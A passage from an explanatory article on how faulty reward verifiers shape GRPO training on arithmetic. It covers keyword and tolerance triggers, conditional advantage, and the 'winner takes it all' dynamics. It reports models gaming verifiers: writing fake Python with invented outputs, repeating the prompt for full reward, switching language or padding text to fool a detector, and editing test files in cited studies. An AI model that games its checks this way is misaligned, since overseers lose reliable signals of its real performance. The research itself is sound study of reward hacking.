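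| Random: rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with "\[" | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without "\[" | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts numbers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
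| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random reward errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. A verifier that gave full marks to half of all wrong answers throughout training did far less damage than one that gave full marks only for a single word.

OLMo lost more, finishing 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. That was twice the loss from accepting half of its wrong answers. The σ in the formula would suggest this difference for a model that gets most sums right. At 90% accuracy, the gap in advantage is about 2.3 with 50% false positives but only 1.0 with 50% false negatives. But Qwen's results differ by two points in the opposite direction, so the formula can't fully explain the results. It is also unclear from 500 steps whether OLMo was only delayed. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which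 shrinks the updates towards the end, so the model would have levelled off even if it had more to learn.

### Learning a way of working

The two keyword runs used the same rule with different words, but the first ended in a plateau and the second in a collapse. Egashira and colleagues read the outputs to find out what the models had learned. In both runs, the model had started writing the kind of text in which it normally used the word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers.

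In the "Certainly" case, the rewarded text was the opening of a helpful reply. The model wrote "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The model could still do real arithmetic after this opener, but the opener guaranteed a reward. Once nearly every answer began with it, correct and incorrect sums received the same reward, so the reward did little to improve the model's arithmetic further.

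Along with the word "python", the model wrote code that no interpreter ran, followed by a made-up output, as in the earlier example that ended in −33.054. It wrote this instead of the subtraction and addition that had previously led it to correct answers. Rewarding the word therefore trained the model to replace a method that often worked with one that almost never did.

After the "Certainly" run, Qwen solved 90.0% of sums at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), compared with 91.0% after the clean run. It could still do the arithmetic, but not reliably. After the "python" run, its pass@16 was only 4.0%. OLMo also kept much of its ability after the "Certainly" run, with a pass@16 of 82.6% compared with 96.2% after the clean run, but it lost most of that ability after the "python" run, with 21.2%.

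The plateau is less impressive when compared with a fairer baseline. The 20.6% in the table comes from sampling at a temperature of 1, the setting used in training. At 0.6, which makes the model choose its more probable tokens more often, the untrained Qwen model answered 53.3% of sums correctly. The 64.3% after the "Certainly" run is only 11 points higher. Much of the gain from even accurate rewards may therefore come from making the model settle on answers it already favoured.

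Lv and colleagues observed a similar habit when they dropped the correctness check. Their reward function gave 0.025 for each occurrence of any of 40 phrases that often appeared in good solutions, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, close to the result with accurate rewards, and then declined. A repetition penalty stopped the model from writing the same phrase over and over, but the model learned to reconsider the problem from one viewpoint after another, sometimes after it had already found the answer, until it reached the length limit without giving a final result. As in the "python" run, rewarding only words taught the model a procedure that produced them.

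### Rewards for being nearly right

A reward that accepts any number within a tolerance of the correct answer doesn't depend on a keyword. It may seem harmless, since a nearly correct answer is usually better than a wildly wrong one. For the sum with the answer 79.637, a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.67 to 87.60, and a tolerance of 100% accepts anything from zero to about 159.27.

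Both models quickly learned to give answers in the accepted range. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rewards were 1 and training stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because careful arithmetic was still a good way to get close. The tighter tolerance was better by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo, although its range was a tenth as wide. It mattered more that the models could hit either range without getting the sum exactly right.

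Egashira and colleagues then accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct number. For 79.637 with a 10% tolerance, the verifier would accept numbers up to 87.60 but nothing below 79.637, or the reverse. This one-sided verifier makes fewer errors, because every wrong answer it accepts would also pass the two-sided check, so its initial false-positive rate is lower and its initial J is higher. Nevertheless, it produced worse results, especially for OLMo, where training could collapse instead of levelling off.

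The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. A model that is unsure of the exact digits is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the middle of the accepted range. With a two-sided tolerance, the middle is the correct answer, so doing the sum properly gives the same number. If the correct answer is 79.637 and only numbers above it count as near misses, the middle is about 83.6. A model that aims there can make a small error and still be rewarded, whereas an answer slightly below 79.637 earns nothing.

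### Why J misses the collapse

The word and tolerance rules never reject a correct answer, so their true-positive rate is always 1 and J is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For the "python" rule, J starts close to 1, because few wrong answers contain the word, and falls towards zero as more of them do, but it is never negative. If Rad and colleagues' result applied to this kind of error, accuracy could rise quickly, slowly or not at all, but it could not fall. When half the wrong answers were accepted at random, J was only 0.5 throughout training, and Qwen still finished at 82.2%.

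The formula for the gap still holds as an average over all correct and all wrong answers. It fails to predict what happens during training because it treats all wrong answers alike, while the rule rewards only those containing "python" and so changes how often the model writes them.

J can also underestimate learning when a verifier rejects correct answers. When the rule rejected all English answers, nearly every correct answer at the start earned no reward. The false-negative rate was therefore close to 100% and J was close to zero, which would suggest almost no learning. Accuracy still rose after a long delay, because the models found ways around the rule.

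### Avoiding false negatives

Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, but two of those three contain the forbidden "\[". The verifier rewards only the correct answer without "\[". That answer gets an advantage of +1.73, while the two rejected correct answers get −0.58, the same as the wrong one. Once the model stops using "\[", the rule no longer rejects correct answers, and the verifier works like an accurate one for the rest of training.

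The verifier makes more errors as the model learns to trigger false positives, but fewer as the model learns to avoid false negatives. This explains why banning "\[" did almost no harm, even though it was the most common formatting pattern in the clean run. Qwen finished 0.4 points below its clean result and OLMo 0.5 points below. Requiring "\[" was also harmless for Qwen, but OLMo finished 8.9 points lower, an exception to the general pattern.

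The English rule was harder to escape, because a model could earn its first reward only with a correct answer that the language detector did not classify as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English words but inserted repetitive strings of them, which made the detector misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues count these runs as delays. But they were delays only in terms of the oracle reward, which ignores language and style. A user who asked a question in English would still notice the habit of answering in Chinese or padding the answer with repeated words, even if the sum was right.

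The escape route also affects how errors combine. Adding the "\[" ban to the various false-positive rules hardly changed the results. The researchers also combined the English rule with the "Certainly" reward, giving the rejection priority when both applied. This only delayed Qwen's learning, because its Chinese answers no longer contained "Certainly", but it made OLMo collapse completely. Two errors that separately caused a delay and a plateau can therefore do far more harm together, or partly cancel out, depending on how the model responds.

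If the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model cannot find one that earns a reward, so training on those questions can at best reach a plateau.

### How general the pattern is

Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. In some runs, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a set interval. In most of these runs, learning was only delayed and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%. Models apparently find it harder to control an answer's exact length than to start with a particular word. Wider intervals were easier to hit, and in some of those runs the rate rose to around 50% and accuracy began to level off. An interval around 300 did the most harm, probably because answers in the clean run settled near that length anyway. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

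Repeating the main runs with three random seeds changed the exact scores but not the outcomes. The tolerance and "Certainly" runs still levelled off below the clean run, and the "python" runs still collapsed. Dr. GRPO and SAPO, two other relatives of GRPO, gave much the same results. With Dr. GRPO, however, accuracy under the tolerance rule held steady until about step 200 and then began to fall slightly, as the model produced more answers that were close but wrong. A plateau can therefore be the early part of a slow decline that a shorter run would miss.

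The pattern also held for OLMo3-32B, which is more than four times as large as the 7B model. The delayed runs finished further below the clean run than they had with the smaller models, but limited resources kept training to 250 steps, which left less time to catch up. All of these experiments used the same kind of arithmetic, so they show that the outcomes are robust across models and algorithms, but they don't test whether the outcomes hold for other tasks.

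Starting from an instruction-tuned model, already trained to follow requests, made a larger difference. Random errors and systematic false negatives still delayed learning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But rewarding answers within a tolerance of the correct one, which had only stalled the base models, now caused a collapse at every setting except the tightest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little incentive to improve. The "Certainly" reward led to a much lower plateau than in the base models, perhaps because the instruction-tuned model could already give many correct answers without that opening and learning it helped little. The "python" reward, which had destroyed both base models' accuracy, had no visible effect because this model never wrote the word during training.

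## What decides whether true performance stalls or collapses?

By the end of training under both the "Certainly" rule and the "python" rule, nearly every answer contained the word and received full marks, and only the arithmetic differed. Egashira and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on the kind of work each word accompanied, and they tested this with the conditional advantage.

### Conditional advantage

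The calculation needs a sample of rollouts and an oracle verifier. The oracle scores every rollout, and each rollout gets its usual advantage within its group. The conditional advantage C(t) of a pattern t is the average of these oracle advantages over the rollouts that contain t:

C(t) = (sum of the oracle advantages of the rollouts with t) / (number of rollouts with t).

An invented sample of three questions, with four rollouts each, shows the calculation for the phrase "check the sign".

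| Question | Oracle rewards | Oracle advantages | Advantages of the rollouts with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The four advantages in the last column add up to 2.15, so C(t) is 2.15 / 4, or about +0.54. The phrase's frequency f is four out of twelve, or 33%.

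Each advantage compares a rollout with other answers to the same question, which removes much of the effect of difficulty. If the model writes a phrase in all four answers to an easy question, the four advantages cancel, so the phrase gets no credit for the question being easy. It would get that credit if we simply compared accuracy with and without the phrase. The rollout from question 3 contributes nothing because its whole group failed. C(t) is therefore close to zero for every pattern on a task with many groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong.

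C(t) is easier to interpret as a difference in accuracy. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly and the software samples answers in groups of four. Then C(t) is about 1.66 times the amount by which the accuracy of answers with the pattern exceeds 20%. It ranges from −0.33, for a pattern that never appears in a correct answer, to +1.33, for one that appears only in correct answers. A value of +0.27 means answers with the pattern are right about 36% of the time, and −0.13 means about 12%.

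C(t) measures association, not cause, so inserting a phrase with a positive value into a poor attempt wouldn't necessarily help. The value also applies only to the model that produced the sample. Once every rollout contains t, the average covers all the advantages, which add up to zero, so C(t) is zero whether the model is right every time or almost never. Researchers therefore need to measure it before the pattern has spread. (The method in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*, which regroups answers by a metric such as their length, is a different idea despite its name.)

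### Three-word phrases as triggers

Two trigger words can only suggest a relationship between C(t) and the outcome of training, so Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many triggers, using OLMo3-7B on the same decimal sums. They chose three-word phrases because a phrase is more specific to one way of solving the sums than a single token is.

The researchers sampled 10,240 answers from the base model and found 510 phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They removed phrases containing symbols or numbers, which are hard to connect with a behaviour, leaving 149. Only 30 of these had a positive C(t). For each of the 30, they trained one model with a verifier that gave full marks to any answer containing the phrase. They did the same for a randomly chosen quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative C(t), for a total of about 60 training runs.

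Among the most frequent phrases, those with a negative C(t) generally led to a collapse in true performance, and those with a positive C(t) generally led to a plateau. Among the least frequent, phrases with a positive C(t) could still spread and produce a plateau, but those with a negative C(t) became even rarer and barely affected training.

The paper gives details for one phrase of each kind:

| Phrase | C(t) | f before training | Final oracle reward | What the model learned to write |
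|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | A correct calculation that includes the phrase |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | "Add … to the result" at each addition |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | A correct calculation without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | The prompt's instructions, again and again |

The phrase "to the result" describes a step that the sum requires. A model can write it at every addition and still do the sum, so its answers usually remain correct. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A base model sometimes continues a prompt by repeating it. When this phrase was the trigger, the model learned to copy the instructions repeatedly without giving a final answer, and the verifier gave it full reward.

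C(t) was almost the same for "let me verify" and "reason step by", but one run finished close to the level of clean training and the other lost nearly all its accuracy. The size of C(t) therefore doesn't determine how much accuracy a run loses. The phrases' frequencies differed by a factor of about two, which fits the overall pattern, but two runs can't show that frequency made the difference, since the phrases also belong to very different behaviours.

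The experiment provides only limited evidence that the sign of C(t) matters. It used one model and one task, with one run per phrase, and the most common candidates were only three times as frequent as the rarest. Many of the phrases probably also came from the same stock sentences, so the 60 runs amount to fewer than 60 independent tests. The researchers also report that the trend was more consistent for phrases than for single tokens, so the relationship is weaker for triggers like "python" and "Certainly" than the phrase results suggest.

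These runs were also shorter, at 300 steps compared with 500 for the main ones. Eighteen hit a four-hour limit before reaching 300 steps, the shortest after 186, because some collapsing models wrote very long answers. Stopping early matters little for a run that had already collapsed, but one that looked level could still have declined later, as the tolerance run with Dr. GRPO did.

### Does the damage follow the product of C and f?

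Gupta and Joshi describe the drop in accuracy as following the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues plot C(t) and f on separate axes and identify them as two factors, but they don't give a formula that combines them.

The four published cases don't fit a simple product. Clean training reached an oracle reward of about 0.9, so each phrase's loss is 0.9 minus its final reward.

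| Phrase | C(t) × f | Loss of oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.033 | 0.22 |
| "add the first" | +0.011 | 0.18 |
| "let me verify" | −0.008 | 0.01 |
| "reason step by" | −0.017 | 0.88 |

The product for "reason step by" is twice as large as for "let me verify", but its loss is almost ninety times as large. Among the positive phrases, tripling the product made little difference. As the product falls, the loss shrinks from 0.22 to 0.01 and then jumps to 0.88. The researchers selected these four cases as illustrations, so they can't establish the correct relationship, but they do rule out a loss proportional to the product.

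In the idealised growth formula, the product gives the direction and strength of the first push that an accurate verifier would give the phrase. Training with the planted error pushes the phrase differently, because the verifier rewards wrong answers that contain it.

### How the reward stops distinguishing answers

A plateau forms because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose that the model gets 65% of its sums right, about the level at which Qwen finished with the "Certainly" reward. With an accurate verifier, the chance that four independent rollouts include both correct and wrong answers is

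1 − 0.65⁴ − 0.35⁴ = 0.81.

About 52 of the 64 groups in a training step therefore have mixed rewards and contribute to the update.

If 99% of rollouts contain the trigger, whether or not they are correct, a rollout receives no reward only when it is wrong and also lacks the trigger. The probability of that is 0.35 × 0.01, or 0.0035. The chance of mixed rewards in a group of four falls to about 1.4%, so on average fewer than one group per step contributes anything.

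The tolerance runs reached this stage by about step 50, and 450 steps remained. At a rate of 1.4%, those 450 steps would contain about 400 mixed groups, which is what training with an accurate verifier would supply in eight steps. (The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If some are much harder than others, unanimous groups are more common even with an accurate verifier, so the contrast is smaller.)

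The model also learns little arithmetic from the few mixed groups that remain. In a typical one, three rollouts earn a reward and the fourth, which is wrong and lacks the trigger, doesn't. The update discourages that rollout, but the model can avoid the same penalty either by solving the sum or by including the trigger. Averaged over all groups of four, the advantage of correct answers over wrong ones falls from about 1.63 with an accurate verifier to about 0.017.

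Solving this with more sampling would take a lot of computation. According to Gupta and Joshi, DAPO filters out groups in which every answer has the same reward. A trainer that kept sampling until it had 64 groups with mixed rewards would need about 4,600 groups per step, and most of the extra computation would go into finding rollouts that happened to omit the trigger.

The height of the plateau thus depends on how much the model learns before its groups become uniform. In the two positive cases, the spread of the phrase explains only part of the improvement. If answers with "to the result" were right about 36% of the time before training, spreading the phrase to every answer would alone have raised accuracy only to about 36%. The run ended at 68%, so answers containing the phrase must also have become more accurate.

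This improvement probably came from the rollouts that lacked the phrase. The verifier gave every answer with the phrase the same reward, but it rewarded answers without the phrase only when they were correct. Because the model used the same arithmetic and parameters for both kinds of answer, training could improve answers with the phrase as long as a reasonable number of answers lacked it.

### Why accuracy falls

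Uniform rewards explain why learning stops, but not why a model loses an ability it already has. A wrong answer with "python" and a correct answer without it both earn a reward of 1, so the rule doesn't directly disadvantage correct answers. The disadvantage appears when we compare methods instead of individual answers.

Suppose the model can answer a sum in two ways. Ordinary working is correct 20% of the time, and Python-like text with an invented output is almost never correct. Under the faulty verifier, ordinary working earns an average reward of 0.20 and the Python-like text earns 1.00. The model can use one method more often than the other, but it can't produce only the correct fifth of its ordinary answers, so the rewards favour the Python-like text.

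Ordinary working is still at a disadvantage once "python" is common. In a group with three Python-like answers and one with ordinary working, all four rewards are 1 if the ordinary answer is correct, so every advantage is zero. If it is wrong, its advantage is −1.73 and the other three each get +0.58. Since it is wrong 80% of the time, its average advantage is 0.8 × −1.73, or about −1.39. Even at 90% accuracy, the average would be −0.17. Ordinary working can't have a positive average advantage in this group however accurate it becomes, because a correct answer only gets the same reward that the Python-like answers always get.

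Egashira and colleagues describe the same process in words. The planted reward produces a negative signal for behaviour that would improve real performance, so the model unlearns that behaviour. This happens only if the trigger displaces correct work, which "Certainly" did not do. A wrong sum without that opener is still penalised, but the model can avoid the penalty by adding the word.

The effect of a spreading pattern on overall accuracy follows from a weighted average:

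accuracy = f × (accuracy of answers with the pattern) + (1 − f) × (accuracy of answers without it).

As f approaches 1, overall accuracy approaches the accuracy of answers with the pattern. When questions are about equally hard, C(t) is negative exactly when those answers are less accurate than average. The sign of C(t) before training therefore indicates whether spreading the pattern would raise or lower accuracy if nothing else changed.

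Accuracy can also change for reasons other than a phrase's spread, as "reason step by" shows. If 12% of the answers containing it were initially correct, its spread alone would have reduced accuracy to 12%, but accuracy fell to 2%. The phrase probably appeared at first in several kinds of answer, including some that repeated the instructions and then solved the problem. All of them earned full reward, so training did not favor the ones with a solution. Unlike answers containing "to the result", those that endlessly repeat the prompt also contain no arithmetic that could improve through correct answers elsewhere in the batch.

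A value of C(t) just below zero can precede a nearly complete collapse, because C(t) averages over everything the model currently writes with the pattern, while training may concentrate on one of those behaviours. Checking what the model writes during the first steps of training would show which behaviour is spreading.

### Triggers that earn a reward only some of the time

A real verifier may respond to a trigger only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues imitated this by giving wrong answers that contained the trigger an 80% or 50% chance of being accepted, instead of always accepting them.

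The tolerance and "Certainly" rules caused a plateau at 100% probability, and training improved as the probability fell. With "python" at 80%, learning was much slower than in the clean run, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen at first followed the collapsing run, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a level below the clean result. At 50%, neither model exploited "python", and training was only slightly delayed.

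Under the original definition, the conditional advantage C(t) can't explain the 50% result, although Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to its being too low. C(t) uses only the oracle's rewards, which don't depend on how often the faulty verifier accepts the word. For a given starting model, the C(t) of "python" is therefore the same at acceptance rates of 100%, 80% and 50%. The experiment changed the reward that the word brought during training.

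The growth formula for f suggests a simple rule. Neither Egashira and colleagues nor Gupta and Joshi state it, and the survey lists a theory of errors that a model can exploit among the field's open problems. It comes from the idealised model with one question and many rollouts, so the rule needs testing against real runs.

Let the payout of a trigger be the average reward that the training verifier gives to rollouts containing it, and let R be the average reward of all rollouts for the same question. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards,

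average training advantage of the rollouts with the trigger = (payout − R) / σ.

A pattern grows when this number is positive, so a trigger grows only while its expected reward exceeds the average reward, in line with the natural-selection model of Rad and colleagues. Answers with "python" are almost never correct, so the trigger's expected reward is close to the probability that the verifier accepts it.

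While the trigger word is rare, the average reward R is close to the model's accuracy, which rose during training from near 20% to about 90% in the clean runs. The table shows the resulting average advantage of a wrong answer containing the trigger.

| Average reward R | Accepted 100% of the time | Accepted 80% | Accepted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.00 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.4 | +1.22 | +0.82 | +0.20 |
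| 0.6 | +0.82 | +0.41 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1.33 |

At 100%, the trigger's advantage stays positive until every answer earns a reward, so improving at arithmetic never makes it negative. At 50%, the trigger's advantage also starts out positive, but it is much smaller than that of a correct answer, which is +2.00 when R is 0.2. Accuracy can therefore rise faster than the frequency of "python". Once the average reward passes 0.5, wrong answers with "python" score below average and training starts to remove them. This matches the slight delay the researchers observed.

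The rule alone would not have predicted that outcome, because it gives only the point at which the trigger stops growing. Whether the trigger takes over depends on how fast it grows compared with correct answers. If the word had been much more common at the start, or had spread much faster, it could have displaced ordinary working before accuracy reached 50%.

When the trigger is accepted 80% of the time, it has longer to spread, because wrong answers containing it have a positive advantage on average until the average reward reaches 0.8. This fits Qwen's initial decline. It also fits the recovery, if the model still produced a few correct answers. Suppose nearly every answer contains "python" and is wrong. The average reward is then about 0.8, so wrong answers with the word have an average advantage of about zero. A correct answer always earns 1 and has an advantage of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4, or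 +0.5. In the original run, the trigger was accepted every time, so correct answers would have had no advantage in this situation, which explains why the model could not recover.

Two changes could have produced the recovery. The model could have gone back to solving problems normally, without "python", but this would earn more than the trigger word alone only if its answers were right more than 80% of the time. It could also have kept the word and solved the problems correctly, which earns more than the word alone at any level of accuracy.

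Partial acceptance also explains the better results with "Certainly" and the tolerance rule. Suppose that every answer triggers the error and 65% are correct. If the verifier accepts every wrong answer, no group has mixed rewards. If it accepts 80% of them, it rejects 7% of all answers, and about 25% of groups of four have mixed rewards. At 50% acceptance, about 54% do. When every answer triggers the error, the trigger no longer distinguishes between answers, so the remaining errors behave like random noise, which Qwen tolerated well.

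The average reward in the rule is calculated for each question, not across the whole training set. If the model solves most questions but never solves a few very hard ones, the average reward on the hard ones is close to zero, and a trigger with a 50% reward rate still earns more than the average there. The habit can spread to the other questions through shared parameters, while training on the easier questions pushes against it. The decimal sums varied only moderately in difficulty, from three to six terms, so these experiments provide little evidence about training sets that mix easy and very hard questions.

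The run with "let me verify" is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its verifier gave every answer containing the phrase a reward of 1. If the starting accuracy was 20% overall and 12% for answers with the phrase, the average reward was about 0.25, and answers with the phrase had an average training advantage of about +1.7. The phrase should have spread according to the idealised formula, but the model stopped using it.

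Egashira and colleagues explain that the oracle reward doesn't reinforce rare phrases with a negative C(t). But the update used the verifier's reward instead of the oracle reward, and the verifier rewarded the phrase as highly as a correct answer. This above-average reward was not enough to make the phrase spread from its starting frequency of 5.9%.

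## Why does a pattern's starting frequency change its fate?

Training can reinforce a pattern only after the model has written it. If a pattern appears in a fraction f of rollouts on every question, a group of four rollouts has a 1 − (1 − f)⁴ chance of containing it at least once. The last column of the table gives the pattern's average number of appearances among the 256 rollouts that Egashira and colleagues sampled at each step.

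| Frequency f | Groups of four that contain the pattern | Appearances per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 13 |
| 15% | 48% | 38 |

A pattern that appears in 0.1% of rollouts turns up about once every four steps, so its reward affects few updates. With 16 rollouts per question, a pattern that appears in 5% of rollouts turns up in 56% of groups. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare pattern, and *SimHack* (2026) reports that more rollouts per prompt make reward hacking start sooner.

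The instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" is the extreme case, because the verifier's error never affected an update. The model may still have been able to write the word. A run of 500 steps contains 128,000 rollouts, and a word with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would probably not appear in any of them. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO, a kind of answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the length of the run limits which patterns appear.

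Raising a pattern's frequency before reinforcement learning can remove this barrier. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a model can edit the file that tests its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only after supervised fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour, and then cheated in up to about 96% of answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned through reinforcement learning alone to cheat in a different way, by changing the target number, and its cheating peaked at about 60%.

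### The puzzle of "let me verify"

Sampling can't explain why "let me verify" disappeared. At its starting frequency of 5.9%, the phrase appeared in about 15 rollouts per step and in more than a fifth of the groups. Each of those rollouts earned the highest possible reward, so none could have a negative advantage. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because although the number of appearances would typically vary by about four from step to step, bad luck could only weaken the push toward the phrase.

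The table compares the four published phrases to show the puzzle more clearly. It uses the payout rule from the previous section and assumes that the model starts with 20% accuracy and that groups are large.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Average training advantage | Frequency × advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +1.81 | 0.09 | Spread, plateau |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | +1.72 | 0.10 | Disappeared |
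| "to the result" | 12.1% | +1.62 | 0.20 | Spread, plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | +1.48 | 0.19 | Spread, collapse |

The product in the fourth column is how fast each phrase's frequency would initially grow under the idealised rule. By that rule, "let me verify" should have spread slightly faster than "add the first", so something other than its own reward must have pushed "let me verify" down.

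### Competition between rewarded answers

Correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward of 1. Answers with and without the phrase therefore compete for probability, and the training objective doesn't determine how to divide it between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with an accurate verifier, a model that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward however it divides probability among them, and the gradient is zero. The division it reaches depends on the path training takes.

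The same holds for a faulty verifier if we replace "correct" with "rewarded", because the update uses only the rewards. A model that always solves the sum and one that always writes the trigger both score 1.

A small model shows how the path can favor the more common answer. Give each possible answer its own adjustable score, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If training follows the plain gradient of the average reward R, an answer with probability p and reward r has its score changed at the rate p × (r − R). For two answers a and b that both earn a reward of 1, the log of the ratio between their probabilities therefore changes at the rate

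(p_a − p_b) × (1 − R).

If a is more common than b, this number is positive and a's lead grows. Each sample of either answer gets the same advantage, but the model samples a more often, so training raises a's score more often. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed but not the direction.

A natural-gradient update removes this bias. Both answers then grow by the same percentage, so only sampling noise changes the ratio between them. A rare rewarded answer can still become more likely as unrewarded answers become less likely.

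Suppose that correct work without the trigger starts at 20%, wrong answers with the trigger at 6%, and unrewarded answers at 74%. Treating each group as a single answer and following the softmax equations with GRPO's scaling gives this course:

| Training time | Correct, no trigger | Wrong, with trigger | Unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% | 74% |
| 1 | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| 2.3 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
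| 5.2 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 12.6 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

The trigger becomes more common at first because it scores far above the many unrewarded answers. As those answers disappear, the trigger competes mainly with correct work and starts to decline. Swapping the two starting frequencies would also swap the two columns, and correct work would shrink to 1%. With a natural gradient, the same start would lead to 77% correct answers and 23% with the trigger.

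The table gives training time as a multiple of the time correct answers take to reach 57%. If that took 50 steps, reducing the trigger to 1% would take about 630 steps. A real run could easily end while both kinds of answer remain.

Rad and colleagues prove the general result, which they call "the winner takes it all". Among any number of equally rewarded answers, the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability, unless there is an exact tie for first place. The proof tracks the gap between two answers' probabilities, which changes at a rate proportional to its own size. The gap can therefore shrink but never change sign, so the answer that starts ahead stays ahead.

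Rad and colleagues state this for correct answers under random errors. Applying it to a trigger goes beyond their result, but only slightly when the verifier always rewards the trigger. It is harder to decide what counts as one answer. They group answers into "reasoning modes", such as a recurring method of solution, and give each mode its own score. A trigger at 6% loses if all correct sums belong to one mode with a probability of 20%, but wins if they are split into ten modes of 2% each, because the trigger is then the largest mode. A real language model has no separate score for each mode, so the theorem doesn't determine how to group its answers.

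### Evidence that GRPO favours common answers

Experiments with accurate verifiers suggest that GRPO favors answers that are already common. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. All valid proofs earned the same reward. They sampled 32 proofs per theorem and ranked them by their probability under the starting model. On the first 800 training problems, training usually made the most common correct proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the rarest ones.

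The trained model solved more theorems than the starting model when each had only a few attempts. With hundreds of attempts, the starting model did better because it still produced some of the rare proofs that training had not reinforced.

In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in mathematics. After GRPO, more of the correct answers to a set of competition problems were ones that already had a high probability under the starting model, and the answers sampled during training became more alike. Giving less weight to common answers and to tokens that were already much more probable than their alternatives helped preserve rarer answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 68.4% before training, 69.0% after GRPO and 72.6% with the new weights.

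The cause is less settled than the effect. According to He and colleagues, the GRPO objective itself doesn't favor common answers, and the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Park and colleagues point to two features of the update. Common answers contribute more to the gradient because they occur more often, as in the softmax model. GRPO also multiplies a token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the software sampled it, so a token that has just become more likely gets a larger gradient.

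These accounts seem to disagree about repeated updates on the same batch. Under the second mechanism that Park et al. describe, repeated updates should further raise the probability of tokens that are already becoming more likely, but He et al. found that more passes over a batch helped rare proofs. Clipping could reconcile the two, because it stops updates from reinforcing a common answer once its probability has risen far enough, while later passes can still reinforce rare ones. Park et al. leave clipping out of their analysis.

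*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that common correct answers are more likely to be reinforced. It also proves that if training has access to every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. An answer at 20% then gains ten times as much as one at 2%, but both grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them stays the same. The rare answer falls behind only if training misses it in some samples or favors the common answer more than proportionally, as the softmax update does.

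All of these experiments concern correct answers. A rare rewarded error should face the same disadvantage as a rare correct answer, because the update treats both the same way. Methods that protect rare correct answers might therefore also protect rare errors that the verifier accepts. He et al. used a perfect verifier, so their results don't show how large this risk is.

### Where competition fails to explain the phrases

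Competition from correct answers without the phrase could explain the decline of "let me verify". The phrase started in 5.9% of responses, while correct answers without it made up about 19%, again assuming 20% starting accuracy. If those correct answers behave as one mode, the phrase should rise briefly and then decline.

The same argument fails for two of the other published cases. "Add the first" spread even though it started lower still, at 5.1%, and competed with about as many correct answers. "Reason step by" started at 12.8%, below the roughly 18% of answers that were correct without it, but it took over and destroyed the model's accuracy. Treating the correct answers as several small modes would explain why "reason step by" took over, but then "let me verify" might have taken over too.

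Starting frequency therefore affects the outcome but doesn't decide it alone. SimHack found something similar in 325 training runs on programming problems. How soon cheating took hold depended on the training settings and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat.

In the softmax model, each answer has its own score, so one answer affects another only by taking up probability. A language model's answers share parameters, so an update that strengthens one answer can also directly strengthen or weaken another. This sharing can help a trigger that earns its reward on every question, as in the multiplication experiment.

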